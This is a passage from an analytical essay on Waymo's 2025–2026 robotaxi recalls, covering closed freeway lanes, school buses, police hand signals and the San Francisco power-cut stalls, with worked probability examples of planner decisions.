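If a car detects a closure late, stopping is much more dangerous on a freeway than on a city street. A driver behind it who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 26 metres to stop from 25 mph and 104 metres from 65 mph. A vehicle at 65 mph also carries almost seven times as much energy into a crash as it would at 25 mph. It therefore makes sense for a planner to give stopping a much higher penalty on a fast road.

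A high penalty for stopping can also lead the planner to a poor compromise, and a Waymo recall from May 2026 may be an example. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. On 20 April, an empty Waymo reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross but continued at reduced speed. Quartz (2026) places the event in San Antonio during extreme weather.

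Waymo didn't tell NHTSA why the car kept going. But the defect concerns higher-speed roads, so the cars may stop for similar water on slower streets. They would behave this way if their software penalized stopping more heavily on faster roads.

The car should drive on if the water is shallow and stop if it is deep. Slowing down is a good first step while the car can still do either. From 20 mph, gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared takes about 13 metres, so the car must decide before it gets that close to the water. If it keeps rolling because the evidence is mixed, it has in effect decided to enter. A lower speed helps more in a closed lane, where it gives workers time to move and makes any impact less severe, than in deep water, where a slow car can still lose control.

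The car has better options if it recognises a closure early. At 65 mph, a car that recognises a closure a kilometre away has 34 seconds before reaching it, which is usually enough for a normal lane change or an earlier exit. If it recognises the closure only 50 metres away, even hard braking won't stop it before the cones.

Waymo's interim remedy for the flood recall was to keep its cars away from places where they might have to make this decision. On the day of the event, it began using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude faster roads when they might flood. It was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

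### Eleven more entries and a state ban

Waymo began installing the construction-zone update on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. By 29 June, every car capable of driverless operation had the new software. The return was probably gradual, because Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, still described it as just beginning on 29 July.

In the autumn, the cars entered closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight such events between 1 October and 6 November, based on the filing for a second recall, 26E086. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more Waymos entered lanes that a crew had closed with cones. KQED's *‘Hazard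 to Public Safety’* places them on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

The day after that, according to Rivers, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass a California Highway Patrol traffic break, in which officers drive slowly in front of traffic, often weaving across the lanes, to hold it back. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. Potter dates the Burlingame entries and the traffic break to 5 and 6 November, but the later dates fit better with KQED's report of 17 November, which places both in the previous week.

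Waymo has not explained the attempt to pass, but the situation resembles the gap between cones. The patrol car is moving slowly and erratically, so software that treats it as an ordinary vehicle may try to pass it. The road ahead of it is clear because the police are holding traffic back. A planner that doesn't recognise the traffic break will therefore tend to score that forbidden stretch of road as the safest place to go.

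The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's driverless freeway operations from 11 November, and the order became public on 17 November. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five of Waymo's 13 operating areas where it had been using freeways: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. California has no authority over the last three, but a software fault could affect cars there too. Waymo said it would continue testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car.

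Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo announced the second recall on 20 November, and a separate one over manual traffic control. Each recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet, including cars with the newer sixth-generation system that the June recall left out. As of 30 November, according to Rivers, Waymo had no final remedy for the closed-lane problem and was keeping its cars off freeways instead.

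### What the recurrence shows about the June remedy

In the first version of its June recall report, sent to NHTSA on 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements and "additional operational protocols" but gave little detail. The 2 July version lists six changes. The autumn entries show that these changes together did not solve the problem, but the entries are stronger evidence about some changes than about others.

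Waymo's filings list 13 entries over 38 days in the spring and 11 over 40 days in the autumn, but these totals alone are little help in judging whether the remedy worked. Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and the number of freeway miles may have been quite different in the autumn. The useful measure is the share of closures that the cars handled correctly, since 11 failures in 1,000 closures would be much worse than 11 in 100,000.

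One change was better recognition of freeway construction zones. It did not work for every layout, because the cars near Burlingame drove into lanes marked with cones, the same basic cue as in May. Recognition may still have improved a lot. A detector that misses one closure in 1,000 instead of one in 100 would still produce new incidents if the fleet drove past enough roadworks.

Waymo also changed the software to give construction zones more priority over other freeway hazards. The phrase that Wilkins quotes from the November filing, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, doesn't mention other hazards. This is weak evidence that the new priorities worked and that recognition was the remaining fault, because "failing to avoid" could also describe a car that detects a closure and enters anyway.

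The update was also meant to slow the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. This addresses the acceleration that Slade described and limits the harm after the other protections have failed. Neither the spring nor the autumn entries caused collisions or injuries, so the absence of crashes can't show whether the change helped. Comparing the cars' speeds inside the closed lanes before and after June would be much better evidence. The change also won't slow a car that has missed every sign of the roadworks.

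A fourth change improved the response to emergency vehicles, but in Waymo's wording, only "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". The change would have been relevant to the patrol car that followed Slade's taxi, but it may not have applied to the traffic break on Interstate 280, where no report mentions roadworks. If it didn't apply, the attempt to pass shows a gap in the remedy, not necessarily a failure of the new software.

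Waymo also expanded what remote staff can do once a car has entered a freeway construction zone. They may help the car leave safely, but this change could not have prevented any of the autumn entries. Speed also limits their help, because a car at 65 mph travels about 290 metres in the ten seconds a person might need to look at the video and answer.

The remaining change, an operational one, was meant to identify planned construction zones in advance and keep cars out of them. It would be most useful for closures like those in Phoenix, which the road agency had planned. The news reports on the autumn entries don't establish whether Waymo had advance notice of those closures. Waymo either failed to use that notice properly or never received it, in which case this change could not have worked.

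The 6 November update is even harder to judge because the next entries came so soon after it. If the eight earlier entries happened at random over 37 days, the chance of at least one more in the next three days would have been about 48% with no improvement and 28% if the update had halved the rate. One bad closure in three days is therefore plausible either way, though it does show that the update was not a complete fix.

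### Closure data sent in advance

Road agencies know about most planned work before it starts and can send the location and times to the companies that run driverless cars, so the cars don't have to detect every closure from its cones. Scott Moura of the University of California, Berkeley, told ABC11 that agencies doing highway construction already feed such data into exchanges that connect to vehicles.

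This information helps because it changes the map prior. Suppose that, without any notice, the software assigns a 0.1% probability that the lane ahead is closed. The camera then detects a few orange shapes that are 20 times as likely in a closed lane as in an open one. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises to only 2%, and the taxi in the earlier example goes through the gap. If an agency has reported a closure there and such reports are right 90% of the time, the same shapes raise the probability to more than 99%. With a suitable penalty for entering a closed lane, the taxi then stays in its lane.

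Closure data can also mislead the software. A crew may start late, close a different lane or leave early, and a taxi that relies on an outdated notice will take a needless detour. Relying on the absence of a notice is more dangerous. If the software treats a missing notice as strong evidence that the road is open, it might lower the prior probability of a closure from 0.1% to 0.01%. The same orange shapes would then give a probability of just 0.2%. A company that relies heavily on closure data could therefore make its cars worse at handling unreported closures.

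Emergency closures are often in that group, because officers may block a lane minutes after a crash. California's 2026 rules give officials a faster way to tell manufacturers about some of them. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, officials can send manufacturers a zone that driverless cars may not enter during a public safety incident, and any car already inside must leave. But someone has to draw and send the zone, and a fixed zone would poorly suit a traffic break, which moves along the road. The car still needs to recognise cones, signs and patrol cars by itself.

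Advance data would be most useful for planned freeway work, where one notice could protect the whole fleet. All six Phoenix entries were into planned work zones, so an accurate notice could have sent the cars to another ramp before they reached the signs.

### No collisions, but repeated entries near workers

Waymo emphasised that the Highway 101 entries involved no injuries or collisions. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) quotes the company calling them "recent freeway construction zone encounters", and Potter quotes it describing them as "largely isolated incidents". But DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED that Waymo's driverless freeway operations were "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering active construction zones where workers and equipment were present.

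Both descriptions have some support. Fifteen of the 24 entries happened on three days, which fits Waymo's view that particular closures caused much of the trouble. But a regulator has good reason to call the problem recurring, because the entries occurred in at least two metropolitan areas over seven months and continued after two sets of restrictions and a recall.

The lack of collisions is reassuring, but 24 entries are too few to show that the behaviour is safe. If each entry independently had a 5% chance of hitting a person, vehicle or piece of equipment, there would still be a 29% chance of no collisions in 24 entries. A 5% risk would be far too high for people working on the road. Several cars entering the same closure also provide less evidence than cars entering different closures, because the workers and equipment may have been in much the same places each time.

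Waymo's overall crash record helps show whether its cars are safer than human drivers, but not whether they handle closed freeway lanes safely, because a fleet can have few crashes per mile and still handle one rare situation badly. A full assessment of the ban would also have to include the possible added risk of sending trips onto city streets, where the cars meet more pedestrians and junctions.

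The DMV will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. According to Potter, the department wants proof that the driverless system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has set no date for a decision. A few weeks without an incident would be weak proof, especially while the driverless cars are off the freeways. Waymo could provide better evidence by having cars with specialists on board approach many different closures, then reporting how often the software would have entered if the specialist had not taken over.

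## Stopping and then moving too soon: school buses and police hand signals

On freeways, Waymo's cars missed lane closures or gave them too little weight. Two other Waymo recalls cover cars that correctly slowed or stopped at first but then drove on too soon. The December 2025 recall concerns school buses, and the November 2026 recall concerns police officers directing traffic by hand.

A US school bus picking up or dropping off children flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a small stop sign on the driver's side. In Texas, where many of the incidents happened, drivers must stop and stay stopped while the bus displays these signals, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

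Staying stopped can be harder for software than stopping, because the planner repeats the decision many times a second. Suppose it checks ten times a second whether the car may go, and one check in 1,000 wrongly allows it. A 30-second stop involves 300 checks. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one during the stop is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or 26%. Real errors tend to come in runs, so they would affect fewer stops, but a run can also defeat a simple safeguard such as requiring several checks in a row to agree.

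### How making way for a bus led cars to pass it

Waymo's account of the school bus fault, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), is unusually specific. The recall covers 3,067 vehicles with the fifth-generation driving system. Waymo had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. In a release dated 20 August 2025, the company changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, an encounter with a school bus could go wrong in five steps:

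1. The car slowed or stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. While the car was yielding, the software predicted what the vehicles around it would do.
3. From these predictions, it sometimes concluded that the car might be in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
4. The software put clearing the way ahead of remaining stopped.
5. The car set off before the bus had turned off its lights or folded its stop arm.

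According to Waymo, the system "reasoned that it should proceed in order to cease impeding the other vehicle". A bus driver would have seen the car stop for children and then drive past them. This is the best-documented case of a driving decision that was considerate by the software's estimates but looked dangerous to anyone watching.

The features for making way were in the software before August, but they caused this behaviour only after the predictions changed. An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose waiting has a penalty of 5 for delay, plus 500 if the car really is blocking a priority vehicle. Passing a bus with its stop arm out has a penalty of 100, which is far too low.

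| Option | Old prediction: 2% chance of blocking | New prediction: 40% chance | New prediction, passing penalty raised to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 15 | 205 | 205 |
| Pass the bus | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Choice | Stay | Pass | Stay |

The penalty for passing was wrong from the start, but the old predictions kept it from affecting the decision. If engineers had tested the new prediction method only on how well it forecast other vehicles, they might have found an improvement and missed the effect on school bus stops.

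Waymo changed the software's priorities rather than restoring the old predictions. The software no longer puts getting out of the way ahead of staying stopped for a school bus. This is a more reliable fix because it doesn't depend on the prediction being right. The software could also make better use of the stop arm, which the car has already detected, when predicting what the bus will do. A bus with its arm out is loading or unloading, so it is very unlikely to be waiting for a gap in traffic.

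Waymo reported no collisions from this behaviour and pointed out that the sensors that detect pedestrians kept working as the cars passed. Those sensors help, but the bus can hide a child who is about to cross in front of it. Suppose a child comes into view one second before reaching the car's path, and the car takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 20 mph, the car would stop in 8.4 metres, within the 8.9 metres available. At 30 mph, it would need 16.9 metres but have only 13.4, so it would still be moving at about 16 mph when it reached the child.

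### What the bus cameras found in Austin

The first event Waymo attributes to the fault was on 22 September 2025, when one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* gives the same date for an incident in Atlanta that prompted the first federal investigation, so the two may be the same event. NHTSA opened that investigation on 17 October and estimated in its opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), that the investigation covered 2,000 vehicles.

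Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in the number of cars passing buses. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to send out a correction before the next regular release. The correction reached all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, so Waymo had fixed this particular fault before it filed the recall on 10 December.

The Atlanta case also led the school district in Austin, Texas, to check video from its bus cameras. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district found 20 violations since the start of the school year in August, although its bus drivers had not reported any. Waymo did not widely deploy the software with the recalled fault until mid-September, so the fault could explain any August violations only if those cars had received the software early.

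The district wrote to Waymo that five of the 19 violations it had counted by then came after 5 November, when the company had assured it that updates were in place. TTNews reports that in one of the five, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. These cars may not yet have had the correction, since the rollout continued until 17 November. The last of the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the recalled fault is dated 14 November, which fits that explanation. If so, Waymo reassured the district too early.

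The violations continued after the rollout. TechYes' *Waymo school buses probe* reports that the district described another on 1 December, with a bus that was loading students. By January, the district had counted 23, according to Education Week (2026).

### The request to stop driving at school hours

Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students were being picked up and dropped off, and the Atlanta district made a similar request. In an email of 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked on NHTSA's behalf whether Waymo had stopped driving at those times or planned to. The Austin district told Reuters that Waymo had refused its request.

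In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, argued that children "are less safe when a Waymo is passing by one of our buses". Waymo replied that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers, and that their performance around buses had materially improved.

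As with closed freeway lanes, an overall crash record is weak evidence of how the cars handle one rare situation. But if the taxis prevent enough other crashes, taking them off the road for several hours a day could do more harm than good. Instead of a full pause, Waymo could have routed its cars around school bus stops until it had shown that the correction worked. School buses run on schedules, so a district could have shared the times and places of its stops.

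### A wrong answer from remote assistance

One of the later violations, which the NTSB describes in detail, does not look like the recalled fault. On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo was driving east on a five-lane street in Austin with a 35 mph limit. A school bus had stopped on the other side of the street with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it.

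The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed on its right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the arms were still out. The car behind it did the same.

In the recalled fault, the software gave too much weight to clearing the way. Here the software could not determine the state of the signals, and the car acted on a wrong answer from an agent, so changing that weighting would not prevent the error. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, but the agent could have erred for several reasons. Flashing lights are dark for part of each cycle, the three passing cars drove between the Waymo and the bus and may have blocked the view, and traffic that ignores a bus can make its signals seem inactive.

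How far the car should trust such an answer depends on its own evidence. Suppose the software puts the chance of active signals at 90% before it asks, and remote staff answer correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", Bayes' rule gives:

P(active | "No") = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

A car with strong evidence of a stop arm should therefore stay stopped and ask again, preferably a different person. If the software had started with a 50% probability of a stop arm, the same answer would lower it to 5%. That may still be too high for driving past children when waiting a few more seconds would do little harm.

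Five human drivers also passed the bus. Waymo had considered how often people break this law when it decided on the December recall, and comparing its cars with human drivers is a fair way to measure overall risk. But if the remote staff work from a poor view or an unclear question, the same mistake could recur across the fleet. Waymo can correct that mistake centrally, which isn't possible with thousands of separate drivers.

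### The federal investigations in late 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the query covers 2,895 vehicles and will also examine what caused the incidents after the remedy. It replaced the agency's earlier evaluation. The NTSB was also still investigating the Austin incidents in November.

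NHTSA says that most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total is confidential. A rough minimum can still be estimated from the Austin letter. The district said that 14 of the violations it reported happened before Waymo's assurance of 5 November. If NHTSA counted all 14, it must have found at least 15 after the update.

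NHTSA's statement shows that cars kept passing buses after the update, so the remedy didn't fully solve the problem. But a majority of incidents after the update doesn't show that the problem got worse, because that period was much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it. Nearly a year then passed before the query, or about 37 weeks excluding school holidays. If incidents had continued at the same weekly rate, about 80% of them would have come after the update. A bare majority would mean that the rate had dropped by roughly three quarters, even before allowing for any growth in the fleet.

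Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging because the period includes roughly five months of school. But a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or witness catches it and an officer then decides to write one. The share of stopped buses that Waymo's cars passed illegally would be better evidence, and Waymo could probably calculate it from its own recordings.

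### An officer's signal does not stay lit

The hand-signal recall involves a similar defect. Citing NHTSA's recall notice, the Chinese news outlet 界面 reports in *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026) that a car might stop for an officer's gesture and then not stay stopped. The recall covers software released before 17 September 2026. It followed a collision in which, according to Claims Journal, a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer. Waymo completed the update on 6 November and, according to Wilkins, filed the recall on 19 November, along with the one for closed freeway lanes.

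An officer may hold up a palm for two seconds and then turn away to wave on the cross traffic. Unlike a red light, the gesture ends while drivers still have to wait, so the software has to store the instruction to stop. If it relies only on what the cameras detect at each moment, the car may go back to obeying a green light when the officer's arm drops.

Storing the instruction is also awkward in the kind of system Waymo describes, where a slow vision-language model gives hints about gestures to a faster system that drives the car. Each hint has to remain valid for the right length of time. The car sets off without permission if the hint expires too soon, and may stay at the junction after the officer has left if it never expires.

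The software must also work out who has authority. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, asks what should happen if someone who isn't a police officer waves a car through a red light. One reasonable answer is to require stronger evidence for going than for stopping. A car can stop for almost anyone who holds up a hand, because a bystander may be warning of a fallen cable or an injured person, and an unnecessary stop is usually brief. It should go through a red light only if there is strong evidence that the person is directing traffic, such as a uniform and a position in the junction.

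Even a genuine officer's wave may be meant for another driver. At a busy junction, an officer may release one lane while holding the next, sometimes using each arm to give a different instruction. A car that responds to a signal meant for the next lane will set off when the officer expects it to stay. Accuracy on short, labelled video clips would therefore not fully measure whether a car can follow an officer's directions. The car also has to remember the last instruction between gestures, when the video may show nothing to recognise.

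### When the officer is hidden

Suppose an officer holds a lane for 30 seconds on average and is equally likely to release it in any given second. Then a lorry hides the officer. After t seconds without a view, the probability that the lane is still being held is:

P(still held) = e^(−t/30)

After five seconds, this probability is 85%, but software that treated a hidden officer as absent would set it to zero. The probability is still 37% after 30 seconds and takes more than two minutes to fall to 1%, so waiting for a fixed time is a poor way to decide that the instruction has ended.

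Other evidence can change the estimate faster, such as the car ahead in the same lane setting off. If drivers do so 90% of the time when an officer has released the lane, and 2% of the time when the lane is still held, the probability that it is still held drops from 85% to about 11%. That is low enough to justify trying to get a better view, perhaps by rolling forward a little within the lane, but too high for entering a junction. Several drivers in a row can be wrong, as on the Austin street.

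### Staying until clearly released

A simple rule would have prevented the recalled behaviour in both cases. Once a car has stopped for a school bus or an officer, it sets off only when it has positive evidence that the instruction is over. The evidence could be defined like this:

| Stopped for | Evidence of release | Not a release |
|---|---|---|
| School bus | Red lights off and stop arm folded, in clear view for a few seconds | The bus seems about to leave; other cars pass it; the car may be in the way |
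| Officer | The officer waves this lane on, or has left and the signals are working normally | The officer lowers an arm, turns away or disappears behind a lorry |

The rule would be easy to apply to school buses and would add little delay, because the condition for moving again is easy to define and is normally met soon. If the rule added three seconds to every stop, and one stop in 100 needed a two-minute wait because the view was blocked or a bus had broken down with its lights on, the average delay would be 4.2 seconds per stop, or less than 12 hours over 10,000 stops. Drivers behind the car would lose time too, and some might swing around it, which could endanger children. These drawbacks are modest compared with driving past a bus that is unloading.

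The rule has to allow for emergencies. If a fire engine approaches a stopped car from behind, the car should make way, which it can often do by pulling towards the kerb without passing the bus. Waymo's feature for making way is still useful as long as the car doesn't pass the bus.

A strict rule would cause more problems with hand signals, because the release is a gesture that the software may miss. If it recognised 80% of waves, one release in five would need at least a second wave. Meanwhile, the car would block its lane, and the officer might have to leave the middle of the junction to deal with it. Some officers also leave without signalling to anyone. Others may direct the car somewhere it can't go, so understanding the wave would not settle what the car should do. Hogan gives the example of a detour onto a highway that is off limits to the taxi.

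A time limit can prevent endless waits, but when it runs out, the car should call for help rather than assume it may go. The person who answers also needs to know what evidence the car has. In Austin, the car could have sent its question with a recent image of the stop arms and a warning that its software had probably detected them. Each call occupies someone on a small remote staff, so the rule strains that staff much more when many cars have to wait for human directions at once, as they might after a concert or during a power cut.

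## Dark traffic lights: the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Some Waymo taxis stopped at junctions and waited for remote staff to confirm that they could proceed. Requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and stalled cars blocked buses, an ambulance and fire crews.

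### The rule for a dark signal

During the power cut, the city's emergency department reminded drivers to treat dark traffic lights as all-way stops, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Videos show Waymo cars stuck at San Francisco intersections*. At an all-way stop, everyone stops and then takes turns.

Waymo designed its software to follow the same rule. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car may also ask remote staff for a "confirmation check", a precaution from the company's early deployment. In a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates driverless taxi services, Waymo (2026) said that a car waits after making such a request until someone answers.

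Waymo hasn't published what prompts a check. One plausible trigger is a camera detecting no lit lamp, either because the power is out or because glare hides a working lamp. If the hidden light is red, a car that stops and then goes will drive into the path of cross traffic that has a green light.

Suppose one signal in 1,000 is dark on an ordinary day, and the camera fails to detect a lit lamp at one working signal in 10,000. When the camera detects no lit lamp, Bayes' rule gives a 9% chance that the signal is working, which is high enough to justify a check. In a power cut that has put out half the signals, the chance is only 0.01%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a check that is sensible at a single dark signal can be unnecessary when a whole district has lost power, provided the car's software takes the power cut into account.

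Some decisions may have been harder, such as how to respond where police were directing traffic by hand, or whose turn it was at a wide junction full of impatient drivers.

### How a ten-second pause becomes a six-minute wait

Waymo's cars share a pool of remote staff. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), the company says an exchange with a car typically lasts only seconds, after which the agent can help another car. This works as long as staff can answer requests as fast as they arrive.

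In the following invented example, five agents each take ten seconds per request, so together they can answer 30 a minute.

| Requests per minute | Requests waiting after 30 minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 36 | 180 | 6 minutes |
| 45 | 450 | 15 minutes |

At 36 requests a minute, the queue grows by six every minute. If requests rise by 25%, to 45 a minute, the queue grows by 15 a minute and the wait is two and a half times as long. If harder questions take 15 seconds each to answer instead of ten, the agents can answer only 20 a minute, and at 36 requests a minute the queue grows by 16.

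The queue eventually stops growing, because a car waiting at one junction isn't sending requests from the next, but by then much of the fleet is standing still. The queue also outlasts the surge. If requests fall from 36 to 12 a minute, the agents need another ten minutes to clear the 180 already waiting.

Waymo's published figures don't fully explain its backlog. The 7,000 crossings average about ten a minute over the 12 hours from noon, and only some prompted a request to an agent. Two months later, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide. If each request took ten seconds, that many agents could have handled 420 a minute, which seems far more than even a sharp evening peak would require.

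Several things could explain the difference. Some agents were helping cars in other cities, and perhaps only a few were trained for these questions. Answers may have taken much longer than usual, or stuck cars may have asked repeatedly. More trained staff would help if too few agents were available, but clearer questions might help more if the problem was slow answers or repeated requests.

### How many cars stopped, and for how long

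Waymo first detected dark signals at about noon, and its cars had few problems for several hours. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m.

Waymo was slow to publish numbers. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that on 9 January a representative told the CPUC only that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the CPUC's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

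People had to retrieve the remaining cars. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counted at least 63 such retrievals. It also reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops rather than cars. Each car in the area made about two long stops on average.

The total of 1,593 is an imperfect measure of the trouble at dark signals. Waymo pointed out that it includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers, but it also leaves out a car that blocked a junction for 90 seconds. Waymo has said only that its staff took longer than usual to respond. According to SFCTA, the company declined at a city hearing in March to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

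### Fire crews, an ambulance and buses

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) cites city emergency and transport records showing 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Cars returning to their depots still had to cross dark junctions, and those already stuck had to wait for help.

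Fire department records identify three cases in which Waymos hindered emergency crews:

- At 2:20 p.m., the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move it so that other units could get in.
- An ambulance set out at 5:14 p.m. and met a disabled Waymo on the way. Staff called Waymo's emergency hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
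- At a fire near Grant Avenue, the first unit arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo blocked another. The city had told driverless car companies to avoid the area at 5:32 and again at 5:37. At 5:53, a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo.

The incident at the substation happened more than two hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog probably doesn't explain it.

The emergency hotline was overloaded too. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, Waymo attributed the delays to the same surge in requests. The dispatchers were also handling about 40% more 911 calls than on an average day. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about the car that was blocking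 a fire truck.

Seven of the 42 reports describe Waymos blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle was stuck for 41 minutes. SFMTA believes the true number is much higher, because its staff put running the service ahead of writing reports. Police officers and firefighters also had to move cars themselves. Waymo knew of two such cases, while city records show at least four.

The power cut would have jammed the streets even without driverless cars, and SFMTA acknowledges that its records can't separate the effects of the power cut from those of the cars. The evidence is strongest for the three emergency calls, where a particular car was recorded in the way, and much weaker for how much Waymo's cars slowed traffic across the city.

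### Swerving and rear-end collisions

Some Waymos stopped in the middle of junctions, and other drivers had to swerve around them, according to The Business Journal (2025). At a dark signal, a swerving driver may cross the path of another driver whose turn it is to go, and the stopped car can hide a pedestrian from both drivers.

Drivers can also hit a stopped car from behind. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) cites research showing that 58% of self-driving car crashes reported in the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. That figure doesn't separate needless stops from ordinary ones, such as waiting at a red light. NHTSA's 2023 investigation of Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, offers more direct evidence about sudden braking. It followed complaints about hard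 braking and rear-end collisions, and NHTSA closed it in August 2024 after a software recall.

On a city street, a car that has been stationary for a while is easier to avoid than one that brakes without warning, although dark streets reduce that advantage. SFMTA's account of the power cut mentions no collisions with stalled Waymos. The danger of a stopped car being hit from behind would be much greater on a freeway.

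### Earlier stalls by Cruise and Waymo

Driverless cars had been stalling in San Francisco for years. According to the Assembly paper, the county transportation authority wrote to the CPUC in January 2023 about a series of 911 calls. Many of the calls probably dated from 2022, when Cruise was running driverless taxis in the city. Some cars had blocked lanes for several minutes and others for hours. Reports were concentrated downtown, at junctions and on streets with public transport. The authority thought that most stalls went unreported because they tended to happen late at night, when few people were around.

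Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that city officials documented dozens of unexpected stops in the months before August 2023. That month, the CPUC allowed Cruise to run a commercial service around the clock. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and stalled at junctions, and one had collided with a fire engine. The California DMV had the power only to suspend or revoke a permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

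Waymo had a more recent warning six months before the power cut, when its hotline failed during a much smaller emergency. On 8 June 2025, the city sent several messages asking companies to keep their cars out of an area. Dispatchers then called Waymo's hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. SFMTA says the company dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

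### Where a car should stop

A car that needs guidance at a dark signal should request it before entering the junction. While waiting at the stop line, it blocks one lane but may still be able to turn right or pull over, whereas a car stopped in the middle of the junction can block traffic from every direction.

California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the state's April 2026 rules, requires companies to describe how a car will stop safely if its driving system fails. The description must include moving "a safe distance from the active travel lanes", to the extent practicable. That qualification is reasonable, because the kerb may be full of parked cars. But the rule may not cover the stops that caused much of the trouble in December, because a car waiting for confirmation has not failed and is not in a minimal risk condition.

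A car's own fallback may also fail to cover a long wait for remote help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Markey's office, reports that several companies often design their cars to pull over if they can't communicate with remote staff in time. A car in a long queue for help still has a working connection, so software that checks only for a lost connection would leave it waiting in the lane.

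The planner could avoid this by accounting for the expected wait. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 units for entering a junction against a working red light, 0.5 units for each second spent blocking a lane, and 60 units for pulling over. The chances that the signal is working come from the earlier example.

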